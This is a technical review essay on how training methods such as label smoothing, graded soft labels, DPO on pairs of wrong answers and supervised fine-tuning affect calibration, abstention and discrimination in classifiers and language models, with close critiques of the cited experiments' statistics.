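This is about the most encouraging precedent for learning from wrong answers. The student learned what a 3 looks like without seeing one, but the researchers needed labeled threes to correct how readily it answered "3". A model that lacks a threshold for abstaining has a similar problem. The student also had more help than wrong-over-wrong pairs provide, because its teacher had seen threes and supplied exact probabilities, whereas each pair supplies only an order.

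### Better calibration with the similarities erased

Label smoothing, by contrast, treats all wrong classes alike. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the training target is 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each wrong class. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the BMW and 0.01 each for the garbage truck and the carrot.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing greatly improves calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), from 0.071 to 0.035 on the larger ImageNet, and from 0.056 to 0.019 for next-token prediction in English-to-German translation. But dividing an ordinary network's logits by a single well-chosen temperature after training did at least as well, with ECEs of 0.021, 0.022 and 0.018. This does little more than rescale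 the network's confidence, although it can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence.

Meanwhile, the last hidden layer lost information. A classifier has a template for each class, much like a language model's vector for each token, and smoothing pushes the hidden state of every training image to the same distance from all the wrong templates. In Müller and colleagues' plots of an ordinary network, pictures of poodles varied in how closely they resembled a tench, a fish. With smoothing, that variation nearly disappeared. The researchers also estimated how much the difference between two logits revealed about which training image the network had received. Late in training, it revealed little more than which of the two classes the image belonged to.

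This loss made student models less accurate. A digit classifier trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had one of 0.74%. Smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) argued in response that the benefits of a smoothed teacher generally outweigh this drawback, so the practical harm is disputed.

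A network can evidently become better calibrated without keeping an order among wrong classes. Its hidden state may also still show that the network is uncertain about an image, even when it no longer shows which wrong class the image resembles. On images outside the training set, the smoothed network's tight clusters spread out again toward the center, over the full range of confidence.

### Better calibration, worse abstention

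ECE does not measure whether a smoothed network is less confident about the images it gets wrong. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested this by training networks that differed only in α and letting them abstain when their confidence was low. They used ImageNet and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, and repeated the test on CIFAR-100, two sets of customer data and film reviews. Smoothing made selective prediction worse throughout, often while improving accuracy. With the error rate on ImageNet limited to 1%, the smoothed networks had to abstain on almost every image.

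They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on. Each network answered only the 9,088 images, a tenth of the total, on which it was most confident. The table shows how many of those answers were wrong for two common image networks.

| Smoothing strength α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 168 | 470 | 774 | 905 |
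| ViT-S-16 | 125 | 260 | 357 | 548 |

This is odd at first sight, because smoothing lowers every target without changing the order of their peaks. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would only have rescaled its confidence. But real networks fit some images badly. Xia and colleagues subtracted the ordinary training gradient from the smoothed one and found that smoothing adds a downward push on the largest logit of

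α (1 − P_error) − α/K

where P_error is the chance that the prediction is wrong. Take two predictions with equal confidence, one with a 90% chance of being right and the other with a 50% chance. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the pushes are 0.0899 and 0.0499. The better prediction loses more confidence, and the order gets worse.

The remedy requires no retraining. It subtracts the average logit from every logit, then divides the largest result by the p-norm of the whole list, (Σ|v|^p)^(1/p). The quotient serves as the confidence, and p is chosen on separate data. In smoothed networks, wrong predictions tend to have a higher top logit than right predictions of the same probability, and the division lowers their confidence relative to the right ones. This brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones, which gained almost nothing from it.

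Since the network computes its logits from the last hidden state, that state must have kept information about errors that the usual confidence no longer reflected, and much of the harm came from a worse readout. Only comparing probes could show whether the hidden states had also lost information. *MaxSup* (2025) suggests that training can lower confidence without degrading the hidden states. It penalizes the largest logit instead of the correct class's logit, which preserves more of the variation within each class and gives better accuracy on ImageNet.

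### Penalizing severe mistakes

The method most similar to training on ranked errors is training that penalizes some mistakes more than others. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) observed that image classifiers were making far fewer errors than in earlier years, but that the errors were about as severe as before. They measured severity on a tree of classes, as the height of the lowest branch that contains both the predicted and the correct class. Confusing two breeds of dog is a milder error than confusing a dog with a bus, because the two breeds share a branch much lower in the tree.

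"Making Better Mistakes" proposed two training methods. Hierarchical cross-entropy breaks a class's probability into a chain of choices down the class tree, such as animal, then dog, then breed, and gives less weight to the lower choices. Soft labels divide the target probability among all classes in proportion to exp(−β·d), where d is the distance from the correct class, scaled from 0 to 1. A smaller β gives more probability to the incorrect classes, and the classes closest to the correct one get the largest shares of it.

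Bertinetto and colleagues did not measure their models' calibration. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) retrained the models and measured it in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*. The table combines the two papers' results on a version of ImageNet with 608 classes. The errors and severities come from Bertinetto and colleagues, and the ECEs come from Karthik and colleagues' separately trained models.

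| | Ordinary training | Hierarchical cross-entropy (α = 0.5) | Soft labels (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 31.6% | 37.2% | 37.3% |
| Average severity per mistake | 6.97 | 6.58 | 6.62 |
| Average severity per image | 2.20 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| ECE | 1.6% | 4.0% | 59.0% |
| ECE after fitting a temperature | 1.6% | 2.6% | 10.9% |

Severity per mistake improved, but this measure can mislead because it also improves when a model makes more mild mistakes. A model with 20 mistakes of severity 8 and 10 of severity 2 averages 6. If it makes 10 more mistakes of severity 2, its average falls to 5. Karthik and colleagues found that this was largely what had happened. Severe mistakes were about as common as before, and the models had added mild ones. Averaged over all images, with right answers counting as zero, severity went up. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*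 (2022) found that several methods, including soft labels, scored well on severity per mistake on this dataset but made many more mistakes at every level of severity. *Hier-COS* (2025) gives the same warning about the measure.

On photographs of 1,010 species, a gentler setting, soft labels with β = 30, reduced severity per mistake from 2.43 to 2.35 without lowering accuracy. In Karthik and colleagues' later runs, which had a stronger baseline, the same setting lowered accuracy by more than a point and slightly raised the severity per image.

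The targets themselves account for most of the very high ECE of soft labels. With β = 5, every wrong class gets at least exp(−5), or 0.0067, times the probability of the correct class. With 607 wrong classes, the correct class gets less than 20% of the total. A model that matches these targets and is right 63% of the time is underconfident by more than 40 points. Fitting a temperature removes most of the calibration error, but the ECE is still almost seven times that of ordinary training. Plain label smoothing also raised ECE here, from 1.6% to 9.6%, because the ordinary network was not overconfident.

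Karthik and colleagues leave training unchanged and change how the classifier chooses its answer. Let p(j) be the network's probability for class j, and C(k, j) the severity of answering k when j is correct. The classifier chooses the k with the lowest expected severity, Σ_j C(k, j)·p(j). Suppose the network gives tulip 0.40, bus 0.35 and truck 0.25, and that confusing the two vehicles has severity 1 and confusing a vehicle with a flower has severity 2. The expected severity is 1.20 for tulip, 1.15 for truck and 1.05 for bus, so the classifier answers bus. The rule cannot change the top answer when any class has a probability above 0.5, which was often the case, so it reduced the severity of top answers only marginally. But it ordered the runner-up classes much better than any of the special training methods did, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also left the probabilities, and therefore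 their calibration, unchanged. In this case, a network trained only on correct labels already had most of the information needed to rank its mistakes.

Bertinetto and colleagues also ran a control much like shuffling the labels of ranked pairs: they shuffled the classes in the tree and trained again. Mistakes became much more severe, as measured on the shuffled tree, so the models did depend on a tree that matched the images. Yet in several settings the top answer was right more often with the shuffled tree than with the real one. Someone who tested only the real tree and found a gain in accuracy could easily have credited the ranking by mistake.

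The ranking also has to suit the purpose. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) objects to ranking errors by distance in a tree because that distance is the same in both directions, whereas in medicine calling a malignant growth benign is much worse than the reverse.

### From classes to text

Label smoothing applies directly to language models because predicting the next token is classification with the vocabulary as the list of classes. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, used it while fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an ECE of 0.012 with smoothing and 0.050 without, and its accuracy was 64.6% with smoothing and 65.1% without. The benefit was smaller in smaller Llama models, whose combination of a large vocabulary and short hidden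 states makes overconfidence harder to produce. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, extended the test to 42 languages. Tuning a small Gemma model without smoothing raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, while tuning with smoothing gave an ECE of 0.044.

Both papers report accuracy and calibration error but no measure of discrimination. Given Xia and colleagues' results, these models may not have become better at abstaining and may even have become worse. But Müller and colleagues give reasons why the effect on hidden states could differ in text. Their translation model had a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and hidden states of only 512 numbers, too few to place every token's template at the same distance from all the others. It also predicted only about 80% of its training tokens correctly, while image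 classifiers get nearly all their training images right.

Distillation carries over too, but the student inherits its teacher's overconfidence. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) used a teacher that averaged 74.5% confidence on algebra questions with 44.7% accuracy. Its student averaged 48% confidence with 26.6% accuracy. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the correct option from the teacher's hidden states, and used that network's probabilities as the student's targets instead. The new student averaged 35.5% confidence with 29.4% accuracy. The teacher's hidden states evidently contained information that could produce better probabilities than its output did. However, matching average confidence to accuracy is a weak test, which the hypothetical model A would pass.

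In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), language models trained on only the teacher's top choice became calibrated about what the teacher would choose, while models trained on the teacher's full distribution did not. A model's confidence seems to become reliable about whatever its training target was. By that logic, training on wrong-over-wrong pairs would most directly produce reliable confidence about which of two errors is less wrong.

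The classifier results carry over less well to whole answers than to single tokens. An open question has no fixed list of wrong answers and usually no tree to grade them by, and several differently worded answers may all be right. Smoothing over tokens also doesn't treat all wrong answers alike, since a wrong answer can share most of its tokens with a right one. A more basic difference is that every smoothed or graded label in these experiments gave the correct class the largest share, which tied the network's confidence at least loosely to the truth. A wrong-over-wrong pair lacks that tie because it contains no correct answer.

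## Language models trained only on pairs of wrong answers

Yao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, only on pairs of wrong answers, with one ranked above the other. The pairs came from four tasks, and the model's expected calibration error fell by 0.044 on average. Nearly all of that improvement came from two tasks on which the model had rarely been right. On those tasks, the improvement seems to have come mostly from the model giving more right answers after training, and much less from lower confidence.

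### Four tasks with degrees of error

Ranking wrong answers requires a measure of how close each one is to the right answer, so the researchers chose four tasks that have such a measure.

| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | Pick one of four ways to fill three blanks with names that fit a list of facts | Share of blanks filled correctly |
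| NLGraph | Find the shortest path between two points in a network | 1 for the shortest path, 0 for the longest path without repeated points, and in proportion between them |
| Biographies | Write a biography of a named person | Share of factual claims that Wikipedia passages support |
| COM² | Pick the most plausible answer to a commonsense question | Plausibility according to Vera, a separate model |

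If the shortest path has length 5 and the longest has length 15, a path of length 8 scores 0.7 and one of length 11 scores 0.4. Path lengths are exact, but the other measures are rougher. A biography has no single correct version, so Yao and colleagues counted one as correct if Wikipedia supported more than 90% of its claims. In one of their examples, a biography of the Brazilian politician Lula reached 92.5% after training, although it described him as still in prison. The original version reached only 83.6%, but it correctly said that he took office as president in January 2023.

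### Asking models to rank errors

These measures depend on the correct answer or on models trained with correct answers, so they are unavailable in the cases where wrong-over-wrong training would be most useful. The researchers therefore tested whether language models could rank the wrong answers. Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers to every question. The researchers discarded the correct answers, ordered the rest in several ways, and counted how often each order agreed with the measure. Guessing would agree half the time.

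Treating the longer answer as less wrong was correct 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Choosing the wrong answer that a model gave more often in ten samples reached 55%, and choosing the one with the more probable tokens reached 57%. Asking a model directly which of two answers was less wrong reached 56%. Since a model's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, the researchers asked again with the answers swapped and kept only the verdicts that didn't change. GPT-4o gave the same verdict both times on 60% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 on only 13%. The most accurate method had a model grade five answers at a time from 0 to 5, then kept only the 10% of pairs whose grades differed most. It averaged 62%, and reached 70.9% with GPT-4o as the grader.

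The 70.9% is an average of very different results. On errors by Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o's grades agreed with the measure for 79% of pairs in Knowledge Crosswords and 80% in the biographies, but for 65% in the network task and only 53% in COM². On its own crossword errors, GPT-4o did worse than guessing, at 40%. It was also much better at recognizing near misses than at ranking worse answers. It graded answers with two correct blanks above those with one in 87% of pairs, but answers with one correct blank above those with none in only 53%.

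### What changed after training

For each task, Yao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs per run. They used QLoRA, which compresses the model and trains only a small set of added weights. The pairs came either from the model's own errors or from the errors of all three models. Three of the four orders came from GPT-4o. One used its pairwise verdicts, and the other two used its grades, keeping only the pairs in the top half or the top tenth of grade differences. The fourth was the reference order from the measure itself, which the paper calls the oracle. Four tasks, two sources of errors and four orders make 32 comparisons with the original model.

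On average, the remaining errors moved 0.074 closer to the correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.045, and ECE fell by 0.044. Pairwise verdicts on the model's own errors reduced ECE the most, by 0.094 on average. ECE fell in 23 of the 32 comparisons, but the average fall over each task's eight runs varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
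| Knowledge Crosswords | 0.555 | 0.587 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| NLGraph | 0.142 | 0.225 | 0.649 | 0.542 |
| Biographies | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.576 | 0.521 |
| COM² | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.053 | 0.052 |

The network task and the biographies accounted for 92% of the total improvement in ECE. On the two multiple-choice tasks, ECE barely changed on average. When the model's own errors were ranked in the reference order, ECE worsened on both, rising from 0.235 to 0.279 on Knowledge Crosswords and from 0.053 to 0.064 on COM². A perfect ranking of the model's mistakes therefore did not reliably improve even ECE, the measure on which the paper bases its claim.

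Yao and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement because the model isn't limited to a few fixed options. But the model was also most overconfident on these tasks, and a model that is right 3% or 14% of the time can greatly lower its ECE by becoming slightly less confident in every answer.

The researchers also trained on an equal mix of wrong-over-wrong and right-over-wrong pairs for the three tasks other than biographies. The best mixture improved ECE by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.100 for the corresponding run with errors alone on the same tasks. The 0.094 average for errors alone isn't comparable because it covers a different set of tasks. On the network task, the mixture and the errors-only run have identical accuracy, ECE and closeness to three decimals, so the paper may have reported one run twice. The mixture's advantage comes from Knowledge Crosswords,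 where ECE fell to 0.065 with the mixture and to 0.096 with errors alone.

The case for mixing is stronger in the averages over all runs on these three tasks. Training on pairs of wrong answers alone improved ECE by 0.040, on right-over-wrong pairs alone by 0.047, and on mixtures by 0.081. The corresponding gains in accuracy were 0.043, 0.114 and 0.083. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that preference training usually harms calibration because the data lack comparisons between wrong answers. The averages fit this hypothesis, but the ECE average for right-over-wrong pairs covers only six results, and in one of them ECE on COM² rose from 0.053 to 0.183. Without that result, the average improvement would be 0.083, about the same as for mixtures.

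### Splitting the gain

For an overconfident model that gives every answer the same confidence, ECE is simply that confidence minus accuracy. When confidence varies, the same holds for the average, as long as the model is overconfident in every group of answers:

ECE = average confidence − accuracy

The improvement in ECE then equals the rise in accuracy plus the fall in average confidence. On the network task with pairwise verdicts on the model's own errors, training reduced ECE from 0.649 to 0.493 and raised accuracy from 0.142 to 0.179. Average confidence must therefore have fallen from 0.791 (0.649 + 0.142) to 0.672 (0.493 + 0.179). Lower confidence accounts for 0.119 of the 0.156 improvement in ECE, and higher accuracy for the other 0.037.

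This run favors the view that training changed the model's confidence. The other runs on the same task mostly do not.

| Errors from | Order from | Gain in ECE | Due to accuracy | Due to lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Pairwise verdicts | 0.156 | 0.037 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3-8B | Grades, top half | 0.098 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3-8B | Grades, top tenth | 0.071 | 0.150 | −0.079 |
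| Llama-3-8B | Reference | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| All three models | Pairwise verdicts | 0.111 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| All three models | Grades, top half | 0.064 | 0.079 | −0.015 |
| All three models | Grades, top tenth | 0.127 | 0.161 | −0.034 |
| All three models | Reference | 0.175 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| **Average** | | **0.107** | **0.083** | **0.024** |

Higher accuracy accounts for 77% of the average gain. In three runs the model became more confident, and its ECE improved only because accuracy rose faster. One would expect the squeezing effect to raise confidence. By the same calculation, higher accuracy accounts for 97% of the gain on the biographies.

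The split depends on the assumption that the model was overconfident in every group. If it was underconfident in some group, its ECE was larger than average confidence minus accuracy, and the implied confidence is too high. The assumption seems reasonable for a model that is right 14% of the time, and the paper's examples roughly agree with the implied averages. The original model's confidence was 0.775 in one wrong path, compared with an implied average of 0.791, and 0.599 in the biography of Lula, compared with 0.603. The assumption would be much less safe for COM², where the original model was already nearly calibrated.

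### What the confidence numbers measure

Yao and colleagues compute confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Their printed formula sums the negative logarithms of these probabilities, which would measure the probability of the whole answer. But they report a value of only 0.512 for the biography of Lula, which is several hundred words long. If this were a sum, the model would have assigned the entire text a probability of 60%, which isn't credible for a long text sampled at random. The figure makes sense as an average, where a typical token has a probability of 60%. For comparison, a 200-token answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.775 has a sequence probability of around 10⁻²².

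An average per token mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring near zero, but the confidence score covers every step of the written reasoning, including routine phrases unrelated to whether the answer is right. In the paper's example of better calibration, the model gave the same wrong path of length 6 before and after training, and its confidence fell from 0.775 to 0.689. But the first response mostly recites the textbook steps of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, while the second fills in a list of distances for this particular network. Such a list is harder to predict whether or not the answer is right, so the drop may reflect a change in how the model writes out its work more than a change in its estimate of whether the answer is right.

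To find out, one would compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers before and after training. The paper and its appendices report no AUROC or other measure of discrimination, and no probes of the hidden states. ECE and accuracy don't show whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. After the training run with pairwise verdicts, the model might have given every answer in the network task a confidence of 0.672. Or it might have given half of its answers 0.772 and been right on 30% of them, and given the other half 0.572 and been right on 5.8%. Accuracy is 0.179 and ECE 0.493 in both cases, but the AUROC is 0.50 in the first and 0.71 in the second. The published results are compatible with rescaling, a readout change or a representation change, and also with none of these where accuracy explains the whole gain.

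### Small test sets and other sources of noise

The researchers set aside about a tenth of each task's questions for testing, which leaves about 63 questions for three of the tasks and 38 for the network task. They apparently scored ten sampled answers to each network question, since an accuracy of 0.142 matches 54 correct answers out of 380 but no whole number out of 38. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the test is less informative than one with 380 separate questions. The standard error of that accuracy is between 0.018, if all the answers are independent, and 0.057, if the ten answers to each question are always all right or all wrong. Comparing the same questions before and after training removes some of this noise, but a gain in accuracy of 0.037 could still easily be chance. Gains of 0.150 and 0.161 are harder to attribute to chance.

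Small samples also inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right two thirds of the time and gives all its answers about the same confidence. On 62 independent questions, its ECE would still average about 0.05, because the observed accuracy rarely matches the true accuracy. The original model's ECE on COM² was 0.053. The ECEs after training, from 0.020 to 0.067, are therefore weak evidence of whether calibration on that task got better or worse.

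Every run used the same random seed, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. The researchers chose the training settings from 81 combinations of learning rate, schedule, weight decay and number of passes through the data, using validation sets as small as the test sets. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to these choices. On the network task, they also replaced DPO with four other preference-training methods, without retuning. SimPO collapsed in all six setups and IPO in four, while SPPO and ORPO left the model worse than the original.

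The marking itself may have added errors. The appendix lists one response as a failure, with a remark that its total is wrong. But the response gives the path through points 0, 3 and 4 with a total length of 4, and both match the paper's own answer key. The example may have been chosen by mistake, or the automatic marking may sometimes have rejected right answers.

### Tasks outside the training data

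If training taught the models something general about their reliability, the benefit should extend to other tasks. Yao and colleagues took the models trained on COM² and tested them on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Similarly, they tested the models trained to find shortest paths on maximum flow, which asks how much can pass through a network from one point to another. Errors moved 0.118 closer to the correct answer on average and ECE fell by 0.029, but accuracy rose by only 0.002.

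An improvement in ECE without higher accuracy is better evidence for the calibration claim. Most of this improvement came from maximum flow, where ECE fell by about 0.05, compared with 0.01 on HellaSwag. Using the same split as before, lower confidence accounts for 0.039 of the maximum-flow gain and accuracy for 0.012, the reverse of the pattern for shortest paths. But the model initially got only 7% of these problems right, so a uniform drop in confidence would produce the same result. The evidence is also limited because there were only 35 test questions.

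Training on the reference order for shortest paths raised the closeness of maximum-flow errors less than training on GPT-4o's orders did. The average closeness was 0.112 before training. It rose to between 0.326 and 0.348 with GPT-4o's orders, but to only 0.151 and 0.202 with the reference order. A possible reason is that GPT-4o read the reasoning in each answer, while the reference order was based only on path length. Sound reasoning could help with other network problems, whereas skill at finding short paths might not.

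The researchers found no benefit when they also trained and tested models on two datasets without a measure of closeness, SciBench (college science problems) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). On SciBench, accuracy started at 0.105 and ended between 0.068 and 0.108, while ECE improved in two runs and worsened in two. The model was about as overconfident on SciBench as on shortest paths, so if training on ranked errors generally lowered confidence, ECE should have improved there too.

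### Whether the order mattered

The accuracy of an order hardly predicted the gains from training. Its correlation was −0.013 with the gain in ECE, 0.002 with the gain in accuracy and 0.260 with the gain in closeness. GPT-4o's grades, when limited to the top tenth of differences, agreed with the reference more often than its pairwise verdicts did, but training on them improved ECE by only 0.017 on average over both sources of errors, compared with 0.071 for the pairwise verdicts.

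The runs on COM² come closest to a test with random labels. GPT-4o's ordering of the model's own COM² errors agreed with the reference only 53% to 54% of the time, barely above chance. ECE still fell in all three runs that used this ordering, from 0.053 to as low as 0.020, while training on the reference order raised it. These differences are within the noise, and Vera's scores are an imperfect reference, but the results don't suggest that the order helped. Yao and colleagues did not train on deliberately shuffled or reversed labels.

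DPO can tolerate many wrong labels, so a weak correlation between label accuracy and benefit does not necessarily mean that the order was irrelevant. All pairs start with equal weight, so a flipped label pushes the model just as hard in the opposite direction. If a share p of the labels is right and the mistakes are random, the average push is 2p − 1 times as strong as with perfect labels. At 70.9% this factor is 0.42, so the push is weaker but still in the right direction. A higher learning rate or more passes through the data can make up for the loss, and the researchers tuned both. This argument no longer holds for COM², where the factor is below 0.1.

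The runs also differed in more than label accuracy. Keeping only the tenth of pairs with the largest differences in grade changes which errors the model sees, and the model may see the same pairs repeatedly. About 300 training questions with ten answers each yield at most 13,700 pairs, so a tenth is at most 1,370, but training used 4,000.

Geng and colleagues, whose work on weak answers builds on this experiment, ran the controls for skill that it lacked. When both responses in a pair had three bold headings, so that their order carried no information, DPO left the number of headings almost unchanged, at 6.1 compared with 5.9. In a more realistic test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model, and its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the preference reversed, the score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. They also relabeled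 one of their datasets using GPT-4o instead of always preferring the larger model's answer. The two sets of labels disagreed on 19.5% of pairs, but this had little effect on the resulting models, which scored 62.9 and 63.4.

They prove a version of this for a simple classifier that learns from the labels of two teachers, one better than the other. The student moves toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. Many labels may be wrong, and both teachers may be weaker than the student, but the difference between the teachers still points toward the truth on average. The teachers' mistakes do little harm as long as they are mostly unrelated to the student's own. By this reasoning, training on errors ranked by an unreliable judge could improve a model's skill. The proof concerns accuracy and does not address how sure the student should be.

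*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) sampled solutions to mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter one with DPO. It tested all four combinations of right and wrong answers, including pairs in which the wrong answer was preferred. The starting model solved about 71.1% of the problems, and every combination improved it, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The paper concludes that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from whether the final answer is right. Training on wrong-over-wrong pairs can therefore raise accuracy, as it did for Yao and colleagues, but such a gain doesn't show that the model learned how wrong its answers were. Some of the gain might come from DPO on mathematical text of any kind.

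The kind of labeling mistake also matters. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on human preferences favored the better answer in 63.3% of pairs when the labels were clean. Flipping 20% of the labels at random barely changed this (62.9%), and flipping 40% lowered it to 57.0%. But when the flips depended on the length of the answers, flipping just 10% lowered it to 51.7%. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the model learns systematic ones as a rule. A judge such as GPT-4o is likely to make some systematic mistakes, so the percentage of pairs it orders correctly doesn't fully describe what a model learns from its labels.

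A control with random labels can give mixed results too. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) is a useful model for such a test. Annotators judged which of two preferences was stronger, and the researchers then flipped half of these judgments at random, which removed all the information in them. Both versions of the method produced worse responses, and their scores tracked the strength of preferences less well, but one version became slightly more accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. Someone who saw only one improved metric, such as a lower ECE, could not have told that the labels had become meaningless.

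The most relevant evidence on how noisy labels affect calibration comes from ordinary preference pairs. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels before training models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, ECE rose from 0.101 with clean labels to 0.118, 0.139 and 0.162 with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped. Unlike in the wrong-answers-only experiment, better labels clearly went with better calibration. But performance also fell, from 58.7% with clean labels to 42.1% with 30% flipped. The paper calls this figure a win rate, although its value for clean labels matches the accuracy reported elsewhere in the paper. If it is accuracy, the drop of 16.6 points is more than enough to explain the rise of 0.061 in ECE, and the noisy labels need not have made the model more confident.

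## Experiments that compare training objectives

Training the same model on the same questions with different objectives helps show how each objective affects its confidence. These experiments mostly measure the model's output. They can show that training did more than rescale the confidence, but not whether it changed the model's representations or how the model reads them out. Hardly any rank one error above another, so most of their evidence on ranked errors is indirect.

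### One model, three objectives

*Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3-4B, which already follows instructions, on seven tasks. Four have a fixed set of labels, such as the possible continuations of a text. For these, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, scaled so that the probabilities of all the labels add up to one. The other three are school mathematics problems, trivia questions, and trivia questions with supporting documents. For those, the researchers measured confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

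The researchers trained three copies of the model for 1,600 steps each. The first was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a given target answer. The second used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The third used DPO (direct preference optimization), with the fine-tuning targets as the preferred answers. All three were also trained to judge a mixture of the model's own right and wrong solutions.

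| Average over seven tasks | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning also raised AUROC, so it did more than rescale the confidence. Higher accuracy can't explain all of the AUROC gain. On trivia questions without documents, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5% while AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908.

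DPO lowered ECE but made discrimination worse. On the four tasks with fixed labels, ECE fell by 0.045 on average and accuracy rose by 0.055. Because the model was overconfident in every group of answers on these tasks, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so average confidence must have risen. After DPO, nine tenths of the model's answers about text continuations had confidence that rounded to 1.000, though accuracy among those answers varied from 73% to 98%. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence on the same task ranged from 0.51 for the least confident tenth of answers, which were right 57% of the time, to 0.996 for the most confident tenth, which were always right.

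The paper's explanation is that supervised fine-tuning matches the model's probabilities to frequencies in the data, while GRPO and DPO do not. Suppose the model judges many similar answers, 70% of which are right, and outputs "Yes" with probability p. The average fine-tuning loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. Under GRPO, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. Always giving the more likely verdict maximizes the average reward, so training pushes the model's confidence toward certainty.

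DPO produces nearly the same result by a different mechanism. At its exact optimum, it multiplies the frozen copy's odds of "Yes" by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). The experiment used β = 0.05, which makes the factor about 23 million. With β = 1, the factor would be 2.3, and a model that started at even odds would end at exactly 70%. Preference training therefore doesn't have to produce overconfidence, but the small values of β that developers commonly use strongly favor it. Real training stops well short of the optimum, which limits the overconfidence.

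None of these experiments tests a ranking of errors, because the rejected answer was a wrong label picked at random for the tasks with fixed labels and an empty string for mathematics and trivia. A model can learn to prefer a solution to an empty string without learning anything about what makes a solution wrong. The comparison also somewhat favors supervised fine-tuning, because its loss directly rewards accurate probabilities for the same "Yes" and "No" that the researchers later used to measure confidence.

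They then tested a system that first answered each trivia question from memory and looked up documents only if the model's confidence was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 57.6% of the questions and gained 18.75 percentage points of accuracy, 95% of the 19.75 points it would have gained by always looking them up. The threshold gave much less control over how often the original model looked up documents. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%, because most of that model's confidence values were close to 0 or 1.

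Much of this advantage comes from the fine-tuned model's better-spread numbers. When both models looked up documents for about a fifth of the questions, the fine-tuned model gained 8.3 points and the original gained 7.9, so at that rate the fine-tuned model was only slightly better at choosing which questions to look up. The test did not include the GRPO and DPO models.

### Learning from answers marked wrong

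A model can also learn from wrong answers without any ranking, if each is labeled wrong. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, isolated the effect of such answers by training one copy of Mistral-7B to produce correct answers to school science questions and another to produce incorrect ones. For each option in a multiple-choice question, they subtracted the second copy's log-probability from the first copy's, then chose the option with the highest result.

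Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came from going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which added nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of the correct answers added less than one. The method worked about as well when the untrained model replaced the copy trained on correct answers. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot teach a model much science, so the model must already have had the knowledge. That would make the gain something like a readout change, though they did not examine hidden states.

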